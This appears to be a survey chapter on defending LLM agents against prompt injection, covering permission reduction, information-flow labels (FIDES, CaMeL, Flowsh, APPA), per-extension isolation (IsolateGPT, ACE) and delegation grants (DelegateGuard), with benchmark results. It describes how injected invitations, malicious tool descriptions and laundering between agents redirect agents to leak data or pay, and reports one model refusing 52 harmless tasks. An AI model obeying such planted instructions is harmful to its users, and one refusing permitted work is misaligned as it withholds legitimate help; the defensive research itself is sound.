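Evoke Security (2025) objects that requiring human approval shifts the burden to users, who often fail at this task. Meta accepts that users may confirm a warning without thinking, and adds that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. It plans to research whether other AI agents could do some of the supervising. For now, it prefers human approval and conventional software controls.

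### Agent systems from 2026

Some newer systems reduce permissions automatically. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a runtime that marks the session as contaminated whenever untrusted text enters the context. It then blocks high-risk actions, such as sending messages, running commands or writing files that will load automatically in later sessions. The mark stays until a procedure outside the model clears it.

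Reading a file doesn't trigger the reduction if a trusted program examines it and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or whether the file is valid, because the model never sees the contents. For the calendar, such a program could check whether the user is free at a certain time without showing the model any invitations.

The researchers tested this defense alongside three related measures in one agent framework. Together, the four blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They say legitimate work was not disrupted, but they report no completion rates. The defense is unlikely to leave all tasks undisturbed, because an agent that answers incoming mail must send messages after reading untrusted text, which the rule forbids.

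*SafeHarness* (2026) reduces permissions only after it detects an attack, so an ordinary invitation leaves the agent fully usable. At the first level, it disables destructive tools, and at the second it also disables network tools. But if the system fails to recognize a hostile invitation, the agent keeps all its permissions.

*SPIDES* (2026), a system for browser agents, instead delays reducing permissions. It keeps attacker-controlled content out of the agent's context until the agent requests it. Revealing the content marks the whole context as tainted, and the user may then have to approve sending data to a new reader. An agent that can finish its task without reading the content avoids the taint and any approvals it would require.

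The best available figures on how much reducing permissions lowers task completion come from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One came from FIDES, an earlier system that restricts tool calls according to labels on the data the agent has read. FIDES can label individual values as well as the whole context, so it is only a partial test of session-wide reduction. The other policy tracks where data came from. The table shows the share of user tasks the agent completed.

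| Protection | Without attacks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Data-provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| AgentDojo's built-in defense alone | 83.7% | 72.5% |

Task completion under the two policies was about the same with and without attacks. This would be expected, because the rules restrict an agent based on where its data came from, whether or not anyone has planted an instruction there. The restrictions therefore mostly inconvenience users when nobody is attacking them.

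The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the data-provenance policy as under the FIDES policy, even though the same system enforced both. Much of the loss under the FIDES policy therefore came from what it forbids. A newer model than GPT-4o might find more ways to finish a task within the rules, but no model can send the briefing if the runtime has withdrawn permission to send mail and nothing restores it.

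## Tracking the origin of each piece of data

Session-wide rules block the briefing along with the leak because they apply the same restrictions to everything the agent does after reading the invitation. A runtime could be more selective if it tracked which data went into each call. The address in a mail call may come from the user's request while part of the message comes from a stranger, and the runtime can apply a different rule to each. In this approach, called information-flow control, the runtime attaches labels to data, updates them as data moves and combines, and checks them when the agent tries to act.

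### Labels and how they combine

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), worked out the basic theory. Ordinary access control determines who may open a file, but not where the contents may go afterwards. Denning's model has a set of security classes and a relation A → B, which means that information in class A may flow into anything in class B. An operator, ⊕, gives the class of a result computed from several inputs. If a program computes a value from a and b and stores it in c, security requires that

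class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c).

If A → B and B → C, then A → C must also hold. Otherwise, a program could get around a ban on A → C by copying the data from A to B and then to C. A ⊕ B must also be the least restrictive class that both A and B may flow into. If the set of classes is finite and has a lowest class, these conditions make it a lattice. A runtime can therefore replace the inputs' separate labels with one combined label, because the inputs may all flow to a destination exactly when their combined class may.

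Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give agents' data two kinds of label:

- **Integrity** records how far to trust the data. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality** records who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text derived from both.

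In both cases, combining data can make a label stricter but never looser.

### The check on the mail call

Suppose the runtime labels the data in the briefing task as follows.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | trusted | anyone |
| Stranger's invitation | untrusted | user and colleague |
| Meeting notes | trusted | user and colleague |
| Confidential document | trusted | user only |

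The policy for sending mail requires that the address be trusted and that every recipient be allowed to read the body. The body can be untrusted, because the briefing has to include details from the invitations.

| Message | Address | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing to the colleague, from the invitation and notes | trusted | untrusted; user and colleague may read | sent |
| Confidential document to an address in the invitation | untrusted | trusted; only the user may read | refused under both rules |
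| Confidential document to the colleague, by mistake | trusted | trusted; only the user may read | refused because of the body |
| Insult to the colleague, worded by the stranger | trusted | untrusted; user and colleague may read | sent |

This policy allows the briefing, blocks the leak, and also catches an honest mistake. It still lets the insult through. A rule that required a trusted body would stop the insult, but it would also stop the briefing.

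A developer can also allow any call that satisfies either rule. The agent could then send private data to an outsider, but only if nothing untrusted had influenced the call. This lets a user deliberately share a document with someone who isn't on its list of readers.

### One context, one label

These results assume that the runtime can determine where the address and the body came from. In an ordinary agent it can't, because anything in the context may have affected either one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of a context to label separately as an open challenge.

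The cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. Once the agent has read the invitation and the confidential document, even the colleague's address counts as untrusted. The runtime then refuses all four messages, much as it would under the low-water-mark rule.

One method of narrowing the label, described by Costa and colleagues, identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone, so that only their labels apply. FIDES and CaMeL instead keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. This partly separates the contexts, but both systems still use labels to control where the data goes.

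### FIDES

FIDES is the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. Its main model, the planner, chooses the tool calls. For the briefing, it could work like this:

1. The calendar extension returns the invitations, and the runtime labels each field separately. A start time might be trusted and a description untrusted.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the planner's context, the runtime stores the field in a variable. The planner sees only the variable's name.
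3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to write the briefing from the stored descriptions and notes. The result goes into a new variable with the combined label of the inputs.
4. The planner writes a mail call with the colleague's address and the name of that variable.
5. The runtime fills in the text, checks the labels of the call and its arguments, and sends the message if the policy allows it.

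The stranger's text never reaches the planner, so the address keeps its trusted label. An instruction in the invitation can still cause the second model to write a false or empty briefing.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, but then its whole context takes on the variable's label. It can get a narrower result by having the second model read the variable and answer in a fixed format. For example, if the user wants the agent to schedule a meeting only when an email requests one, the second model can answer yes or no. A policy may let the planner act on that answer, because one bit can't carry an instruction to mail a document to a stranger. The attacker can still control whether the answer is yes.

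Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can guarantee explicit secrecy. This means that if any sequence of the agent's actions were repeated with only the secret data changed, an outsider would see no difference. This rules out copying a secret into a public message, but the choice of actions may still reveal something. If the agent mails a supplier only when a private document mentions a merger, the supplier learns about the merger whatever the message contains.

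Denning called this second kind of leak an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues leave it out because preventing it would essentially bar the agent from writing anything public after it had read anything private.

In tests of FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded without protection. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner sometimes opened a variable that contained an attack. With both the variables and the checks, none succeeded.

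That zero has two qualifications. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could come through a field someone had forgotten to label. They also excluded a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, including some that changed only the wording of a text.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

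| AgentDojo environment | No protection | One label for the whole context | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES had a completion rate about 8 points higher than the agent with a single label, but 34 points lower than the unprotected one. Most of that loss came from the model's trouble with variables rather than refusals, since FIDES still trailed the unprotected agent by 24 points with the checks turned off. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, that gap shrank to 6 points.

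### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. Like FIDES, it builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the briefing, a simplified program might be:

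```
events   = read_calendar("tomorrow")
titles   = quarantined_model("List the meeting titles", events)
notes    = search_files(titles)
briefing = quarantined_model("Write a short briefing", events, notes)
send_mail(to="colleague@example.com", body=briefing)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The quarantined model reads the invitations but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The interpreter checks these tags against a policy before each tool call.

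The stranger can't add a second `send_mail` or change the address, because the program's `send_mail` call and its address were set before the invitation arrived. But the stranger can influence `titles`. If the invitation's title matches the name of the confidential document, `search_files` may return that document and the quarantined model may quote it in the briefing. The fixed plan doesn't prevent this, but the reader tags do if the policy requires the colleague to be among the document's readers.

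*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones. The guarantee depends on the interpreter, and the paper cites a finding that the interpreter can leave a variable marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition affected its value. Denning gave a simple example of this in 1976. If b starts with a nonzero value and the program sets it to 0 only when a is 0, then b reveals whether a is 0 even if the assignment never runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because features such as exceptions make it hard to guarantee where information flows.

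### When data becomes an instruction

Labels protect data only as long as every component keeps them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how they can get lost between agents, even when each agent runs CaMeL. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants:

1. A database agent retrieves the applicant records, which contain an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider.
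2. The coordinating agent's program treats the records as data and has its quarantined model summarize them.
3. The program inserts the summary into a request to a third agent, which handles notifications.
4. The notification agent treats that request as coming from its user. Its privileged model reads the injected instruction and writes a program that also emails the outsider.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool, if agents can pass results freely. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has two channels between agents. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries labeled data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

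They tested both versions on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents. The data policies were turned off, so the results measure only the effect of the fixed plans.

| Model | Attack success rate: none → CaMeL → multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks: none → CaMeL → multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% → 0% | 91.1% → 84.4% → 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
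| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0% → 0% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

The completion figures for Fable 5 cover only the 45 of 97 tasks it did not refuse. It refused the other 52 even though they were harmless, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

Stronger models generally lost fewer tasks, presumably because they are better at writing a whole program in advance. They also had less security to gain on this test. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points with CaMeL and was no safer, because none of the attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. But these attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 did much worse against the adaptive ones in *BrowseSafe++*. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the attacker words the injection.

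Labels can disappear in ordinary software too. *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that an adapter between two separately built controls may discard a value's origin before the second control checks it. The attacks that plant content in one session and use it in the next showed that saved files have the same weakness.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks the origin of data for agents that run shell commands. A command can read many files and web addresses that its text doesn't mention, so Flowsh monitors what the command opens while it runs. It gives the command a label that combines the labels of the agent's context, the files the command opens and the servers it contacts. Flowsh then stores this label with every file the command changes, and a later session that reads the file inherits the label. This would cover a skill's scripts, which can handle data that never enters the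 model's context.

Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy or the user allows it. It has to check network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. Even a request that only fetches a page counts as sending data.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works when the same calls solve the task whatever the data contains. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. In a data-dependent task, the calls or the answer depend on the data. For example, an agent asked to "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" can't choose its tools before it reads the list.

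About 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks are data dependent, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of workspace tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payments, as its policy requires, but the task then fails. A file gets the same label whether the user wants the agent to obey it or an attacker has changed it.

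In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failures on harmless tasks happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result turns out to be incomplete, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already contains a branch for that step. Sometimes a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

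A planner can handle some of these tasks by listing the possible actions in advance. For example, the quarantined model might choose among "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". The stranger's text can then influence which action the agent takes, but can't add a new one to the list. Whether this is safe depends on the actions listed, and "forward the email" is much riskier than the other two.

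### Who labels other people's tools

FIDES, CaMeL and Flowsh all assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which is a large assumption when extensions come from different authors. In the shadowing attack, a malicious tool's description contains a rule to send all mail to the attacker. FIDES would put that description in the planner's context as trusted text, so an address from it would count as trusted too. CaMeL's privileged model would also read the rule before writing its program. A reader label could still stop private text from going to the attacker, but the integrity check would not help.

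Skills make the choice even harder. If the runtime labels a skill's instructions as untrusted, the agent can't take any consequential action after reading them, but if it labels them as trusted, the skill's author can choose the agent's actions. These systems can keep a stranger's invitation from controlling the mail extension, but they offer much less protection against extension authors.

Someone also has to label the data that each tool returns. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) finds MCP's optional hints inadequate for this and proposes that every server declare labels, such as whether its data is sensitive. Like the hints, these labels depend on the honesty of the server's author, so for open markets the paper suggests limiting agents to known vendors or requiring certification.

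*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) labels data by the server that returned it and checks whether the next server is cleared to receive it. This needs no cooperation from the server's author, but it would give the stranger's invitation and the user's own appointments the same label, because both come from the calendar.

Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, ran into a similar problem when labeling individual tools. The GitHub server's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so no single label fits it. Either the tool has to report the sensitivity of each result, or its developer has to split it in two. The paper's system blocks the known attack on that server, in which a public issue leads the agent to copy private data into a public file. But it requires someone to label every tool by hand and assumes the tools are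 trustworthy.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) is designed to work while many tools still have no labels. It marks their output as unknown and lets the agent use it until a sensitive call depends on it. An administrator-approved converter must then assign a label within a preset limit, or the runtime refuses the call. A company can therefore add labels gradually, but the result is only as reliable as the converter.

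APPA also handles tools that read and send in one step. If a tool fetches a confidential ledger and mails it, checking the agent's current label would not catch the leak, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA therefore adds the label the tool is expected to contribute before deciding whether to allow the call. A tool with a false declaration could get past this check, although APPA examines the actual result before the model sees it.

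Some systems record the origin of data in more detail than simple labels can, and let each tool have its own policy. *SPA* (2026) notes that these systems' guarantees then depend on every policy being correct and complete. Someone with 15 extensions would need policies for all their tools, and would need more policies with each new extension.

### False refusals and relabeling

Even accurate labels can block harmless work. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it. If a runtime did the same for invitations, only the stranger and the user could read the stranger's invitation. The notes are for the user and the colleague, so only the user could read a briefing based on both the notes and the invitation. The runtime would refuse to send the briefing to the colleague, although few people would object to telling a colleague when a meeting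 starts.

These restrictions build up because labels only get stricter, a problem known as label creep. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that when a call fails a check on trust or recipients, reading more data can't make it pass. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how sensitive labels spread through groups of agents. The labels spread less when agents had direct connections to each other and when only a few agents handled sensitive tools. Even the best arrangement didn't stop the spread, so they conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels. Their simulation included no language model and counted calls made under a sensitive label, not failed tasks.

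A restriction can be relaxed in several ways, each of which depends on somebody's judgment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and gives the planner information about labels and policies so it can avoid unnecessary violations. When the planner can't avoid a violation, Prudentia may ask the user either to endorse the untrusted data or to approve a single call. Endorsing an invitation, for example, lets the agent continue without more questions, but it also gives any instruction hidden in the invitation a trusted label. For private data, Prudentia asks about individual calls, because whether to share something usually depends on the situation.

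A developer could also let software endorse data. Costa and colleagues mention raising a document from untrusted to trusted after a prompt injection detector has cleared it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker's text got past the detector, the runtime would treat it as the user's own.

Another option is to avoid acquiring the stricter label. APPA can open a temporary branch of the conversation to read an untrusted page, take back a few fields in a fixed format and discard the rest. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a helper agent can keep its tools after reading untrusted data, because its labels limit what it can do with them.

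On 20 simulated office tasks, APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs, depending on the model and instructions, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Two versions of FIDES that Kravchenko and colleagues configured completed 36% to 46%, with attack success rates of 26% to 35%. The FIDES policies lacked rules that the tasks tested, such as which exact recipients were allowed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the designs. When APPA ran without branches, completion with one model fell to 56.5%, and without suggestions for fixing a refused call it fell to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so those features mainly reduced false refusals.

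Kim and colleagues compared how often Flowsh and a permissive sandbox asked the user for approval. The sandbox asked whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task and completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. When Flowsh ran without a user to ask, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled what the model wrote after the injection.

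Some of that convenience can come from labeling data leniently. Flowsh's example configuration labels everything from software package repositories as trusted and other websites as untrusted by default. Without this exception, installing an ordinary package could block later changes to protected files, but the exception also means that a hostile package from one of those repositories counts as trusted.

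## Giving each extension its own context

Labels let one agent keep all its extensions while the runtime restricts where their data goes. A runtime can also give each extension its own model instance, which reads only that extension's text. The stranger's invitation would then reach a model that can read the calendar but can't open documents or send mail. This targets premise 3 of the four-premise argument, that any extension's text can influence any call. But the user still wants one briefing that draws on all three extensions, so the instances have to exchange some information.

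### IsolateGPT

Web browsers run different sites in separate processes, and Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, applied the same idea to agents. Their system has a central hub and a "spoke" for each app, their word for an extension. Each spoke contains the app, its own model instance and its own memory. Ordinary software, called an operator, carries every message between hub and spokes, so no model can contact another directly. For the briefing, it could work like this:

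1. The hub's planner, a language model, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the apps. It picks mail as the main app, with calendar and files to assist.
2. The hub starts the mail spoke and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and any stored data it needs.
3. The mail spoke's model works out that it needs tomorrow's events. Its operator asks the hub for that function, without learning which app provides it.
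4. The hub replies with the format for the request and the format of the answer to expect.
5. The hub passes the formatted request to the calendar spoke, whose model reads the invitations and prepares an answer.
6. If the answer fits the format and the user consents, the hub passes it to the mail spoke.

Wu and colleagues assume that any app may be malicious and that honest apps may bring in hostile content. They trust the underlying model not to be malicious and assume that someone has reviewed each app's message formats before publication. They don't try to protect an app from text that it reads. The stranger could therefore take over the calendar's model, but IsolateGPT tries to stop the attack from spreading.

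The researchers ran 1,598 attacks, mostly from InjecAgent, against IsolateGPT and a version without isolation. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission dialog, which always included a warning. An attack that reaches the dialog can still succeed if the user approves it, and the researchers didn't test how often users would, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

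Isolation also helped when there was no attack. In one test, a fiction-writing app's instructions were to treat every request as a prompt for a story, while a medical app's were to be factual. A user who reported fatigue and pain got a mixture of story and diagnosis from the shared context, but a plain diagnosis from IsolateGPT. In another, the shared model gave a flight-booking app the heart condition that the user had mentioned when booking a doctor. IsolateGPT required the user's permission before sharing anything. When the user refused, the booking lacked even their name, so they had to enter it again.

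### Attacks through the hub

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, found three ways around this isolation. In the version they attacked, a model in the hub read each app's output before choosing the next step. Each attack involved a user comparing taxi fares from an honest app and a malicious one:

- The malicious app returned a false warning that fare apps were compromised. The hub's model stopped before it ran the honest app, and the user got no fare at all.
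- The malicious app returned an instruction to report an inflated fare for the honest app, and the hub's model did so.
- The malicious app's description contained an instruction to leave out the honest app, and the hub's planner left it out.

Wu and colleagues had tried nearly the same fare attack and reported that IsolateGPT stopped it. In their test, the instruction affected only the malicious app's own spoke, but in the later test, the spoke repeated it in output that went to a model handling both apps' results.

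### ACE

Li, Mallick and colleagues then built ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, which plans before any model has seen an extension's text:

1. A planner reads only the user's request. It makes up the apps it would need, giving each a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs, and writes a short program that uses them. It doesn't know which apps the user has installed.
2. A second stage looks for installed apps that could stand in for the imaginary ones. A model judges one pair at a time, so one app's description can't affect whether another app qualifies.
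3. If several plans are possible, ACE prefers one whose privileges are a strict subset of another's. It also checks where data would flow. For example, it rejects a plan that would pass bank details to a mail app cleared only for personal data.
4. Each app runs in its own container with limited privileges. A separate program passes data between containers, checks its type and stops any app that runs too long.

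The program resembles CaMeL's, but CaMeL's planner reads the tool descriptions and trusts them. ACE's threat model allows the attacker to control everything about an app, including its description and declared formats. A shadowing attack like the one by Invariant Labs would fail at the planning stage, because ACE's planner never reads the rule about where to send mail. A malicious description could still cause the matching model to accept the attacker's app, which would then receive whatever data the plan gives it. ACE also relies on the user to label data sources correctly, and its threat model excludes attacks that break out of a container.

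None of the 1,054 InjecAgent attacks caused ACE to run an attacker's app, and the three attacks on IsolateGPT also failed against ACE. They failed because ACE's design passes an app's output along as a typed value and doesn't put it in any model's prompt. With the best pair of models, ACE chose the right apps and ran them without errors in 75.2% of cases. When one model did both the planning and the matching, the rate fell to between 47.2% and 67.8%. The evaluation doesn't include running times. ACE handles only single requests, so the user can't follow up with "make it shorter".

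### Forked skills, subagents and origin sets

Current products offer simpler forms of separation. In Claude Code, a skill's author can add the line `context: fork` to run the skill in its own subagent context, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with logs or search results. The subagent returns only a summary. Anthropic also explains that users can create subagents with their own tool restrictions and permission modes.

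A separate context and a separate set of tools are different protections. The stranger's text can't make a calendar subagent send mail if the subagent has only the calendar tool, but it can still cause a leak from inside a subagent that has all its parent's tools. In Docker's agent, a forked skill inherits its parent's tools, so such a leak is possible unless someone restricts those tools. Li and colleagues point out in their analysis of skills that the skills standard attaches no enforcement to `context: fork`, so an author can't count on every runtime to separate the skill.

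In December 2025, Google introduced origin sets, which limit the websites Chrome's agent can combine in one task. An origin is roughly a site's address. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. When the agent's planner proposes a new origin, a component that isn't exposed to web content decides whether to admit it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to order the ingredients for a recipe. The agent is allowed to read the recipe site and act on the shop's site. An instruction hidden in the recipe can't get the agent to access the user's bank account unless that component admits the bank's site to the task. But the recipe and the shop's page still share a context, so the recipe's author may be able to influence what the agent buys.

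### What the agents send each other

If the calendar's agent sends free text to the mail agent, the two again share much of their context. The calendar's model may drop the stranger's instruction when it summarizes the invitations, but the stranger is trying to mislead that same model. The fare attack on IsolateGPT worked this way, as did the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between CaMeL agents. A Claude Code subagent's summary also enters the main conversation as free text.

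The runtime can restrict the messages instead. The table compares three kinds of message from the calendar's agent to the mail agent.

| Message | What the mail agent's model reads | What the stranger can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A summary that may repeat the stranger's instruction | Redirect the mail, if both models go along | Little |
| Fixed fields, such as start time and length | A few numbers | Supply false values | The subject of each meeting |
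| Opaque reference, such as "event 3" | Only the reference | Put their own wording in front of the colleague | The mail agent can't summarize or select from the text |

Fixed fields protect the mail agent only if they are narrow. A "title" field that accepts any string can contain an instruction, even though its format is valid. IsolateGPT has the same problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes could validate dates, whole numbers and web addresses automatically, but rely on the user's permissions for raw strings. Web addresses probably shouldn't be validated automatically, because a correctly formed address can contain a sentence from a private document.

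Even a narrow field can leak information if two extensions cooperate. A start time on the quarter-hour has 96 possible values in a day, so it carries log<sub>2</sub> 96 ≈ 6.6 bits, far too few for an instruction containing an email address. But a malicious extension could pass a 128-bit key to an accomplice in 20 start times, so limiting the number of messages would also help.

An opaque reference works much like a variable in FIDES, because the mail agent decides where the text goes without reading it. The stranger can't redirect the message, but the colleague still receives the stranger's paragraphs in full, including any insults. The mail agent can also still attach the wrong item. It can't tell if "document 2" is the confidential one, so the runtime still needs a label on the document.

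A mixture would probably work best for the briefing. The mail agent could read the start times and lengths as fixed fields, while a model with no tools writes a line about each meeting and returns it as a reference. The stranger could then spoil one line of the briefing, which is much less serious than choosing its recipient.

### How an invoice summary becomes a payment

Separate contexts can also lose the limits on a task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give a constructed example with several agents:

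1. A user authorizes a coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text requests an action, such as a payment.
4. The agent passes this request to a finance agent, but doesn't pass on the limit that the task is read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can confirm which program called it, but not that an email prompted the call or that the user had asked only for a summary.

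The damage happens at step 4. The finance agent may never see the hostile message, only an ordinary request from the agent it works for, and its job is to make payments. In a single shared context, the model would at least have both the user's request and the email, and might notice that they don't fit together. Separate contexts remove that chance. Surapani and colleagues say that agents shorten or lose context at each hand-over. The coordinator may describe only part of the task, and the next agent may then use a credential that identifies the program but not the user.

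The hand-over needs to carry the limit in a form that software can enforce. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) defines delegation as issuing a new grant γ′ ≤ γ, where γ is the grant the agent already holds. The new grant may remove permissions and add conditions, but it can't add permissions. If every hand-over follows this rule, the last grant in a chain can't be wider than the first:

γ<sub>n</sub> ≤ γ<sub>n−1</sub> ≤ … ≤ γ<sub>0</sub>

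In the invoice example, γ<sub>0</sub> allows only reading, so no later grant can allow a payment. This works only if the credential states the actual limits rather than naming a broad scope, and if the component that checks it can interpret those limits. The checks can be fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* reports that one system took about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-over.

Keeping a record of the chain isn't enough. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that current token standards can list who acted for whom without reducing anyone's permissions. The payment would still go through, though an investigator could later see that the user's request passed through the coordinator to the finance agent.

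Popular toolkits for building groups of agents leave this problem to the developer. *Delegation Without Trust*, whose authors work for a company that sells authorization software, found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen do not, by default, narrow an agent's permissions when it delegates a task. The researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They also built a broker that narrows permissions at each delegation. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised helper agent could perform all of them with its parent's credential, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed one. The researchers set the first number when they chose the size of the environment. The second is more useful because it would stay about the same in a larger one.

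### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (October 2026) ties each grant to a purpose, a destination and a task that the user can cancel. Every grant has seven parts:

- the agent that holds it
- the purpose, such as "summarize contract"
- the labels of the data the agent may handle
- the operations it may perform
- the sinks, meaning the destinations it may send data to
- how many more times the task may be delegated
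- whether someone has revoked the grant.

A monitor outside the model checks each proposed action. It allows the action only if the right agent holds the grant, the purpose fits, and the operation, data labels and destination are all on the grant's lists. Every earlier grant in the chain must also still be active, so if the user cancels the task, the monitor refuses requests from helper agents that haven't received the cancellation.

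The grant checks labels and destinations separately, so the forbidden-combination problem can recur inside a single grant. Suppose an agent may send calendar details to the colleague and a private document back to the user. If one grant lists both labels and both destinations, it also allows the agent to send the private document to the colleague. To prevent this, the task adapter, which issues the first grant, would have to create two narrower grants instead.

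The researchers tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacked cases, and the monitor blocked every one. Each attack involved an action outside the grant or under a revoked one, so a correct monitor had to block it. In a harder test with multi-turn conversations, attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 runs without protection and 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard completed all 45 harmless tasks.

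The next table shows a comparison with simpler defenses, using scripted agents on the same workflows.

| Protection | Attacked runs that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels on data | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any message that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

By this measure, DelegateGuard was no better than a list of allowed destinations. But it also blocked ten further cases that the list permitted. In five, a helper agent acted after the user had canceled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. So a developer who worries mainly about data going to unapproved destinations could get most of the benefit from a short list for each task.

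All nine leaks in the conversation test came from code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read, and an attacker could get it to include the secret. The researchers prove that a monitor that ignores a message's content and length cannot prevent such a leak, because if it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains a secret. The briefing has the same weakness, since the mail agent must be allowed to write to the colleague. Labels would help if they came from a reliable source, but in the tests that included them, the monitor accepted the labels that the untrusted agent declared.

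The result also depends on the first grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to it "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded because the monitor, though unchanged, was enforcing a worse policy.

### Tasks that need several extensions

Isolation adds little running time when a task uses one extension, but much more when it uses several. Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of their 103 test queries. But 62 of those queries used one app or none. The table shows average times for each group.

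| Type of query | Number of queries | Shared context | IsolateGPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 1.1 |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 1.2 |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 2.2 |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 2.0 |

Nearly all the extra time went into planning and retrieving stored data, which each spoke has to do for itself. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Today's models are faster and cheaper than the GPT-4 version in these tests, but a system with four planners will still do more work than a system with one. Some of this overhead is avoidable, because the researchers started every spoke from scratch and ran steps in sequence that could have run in parallel.

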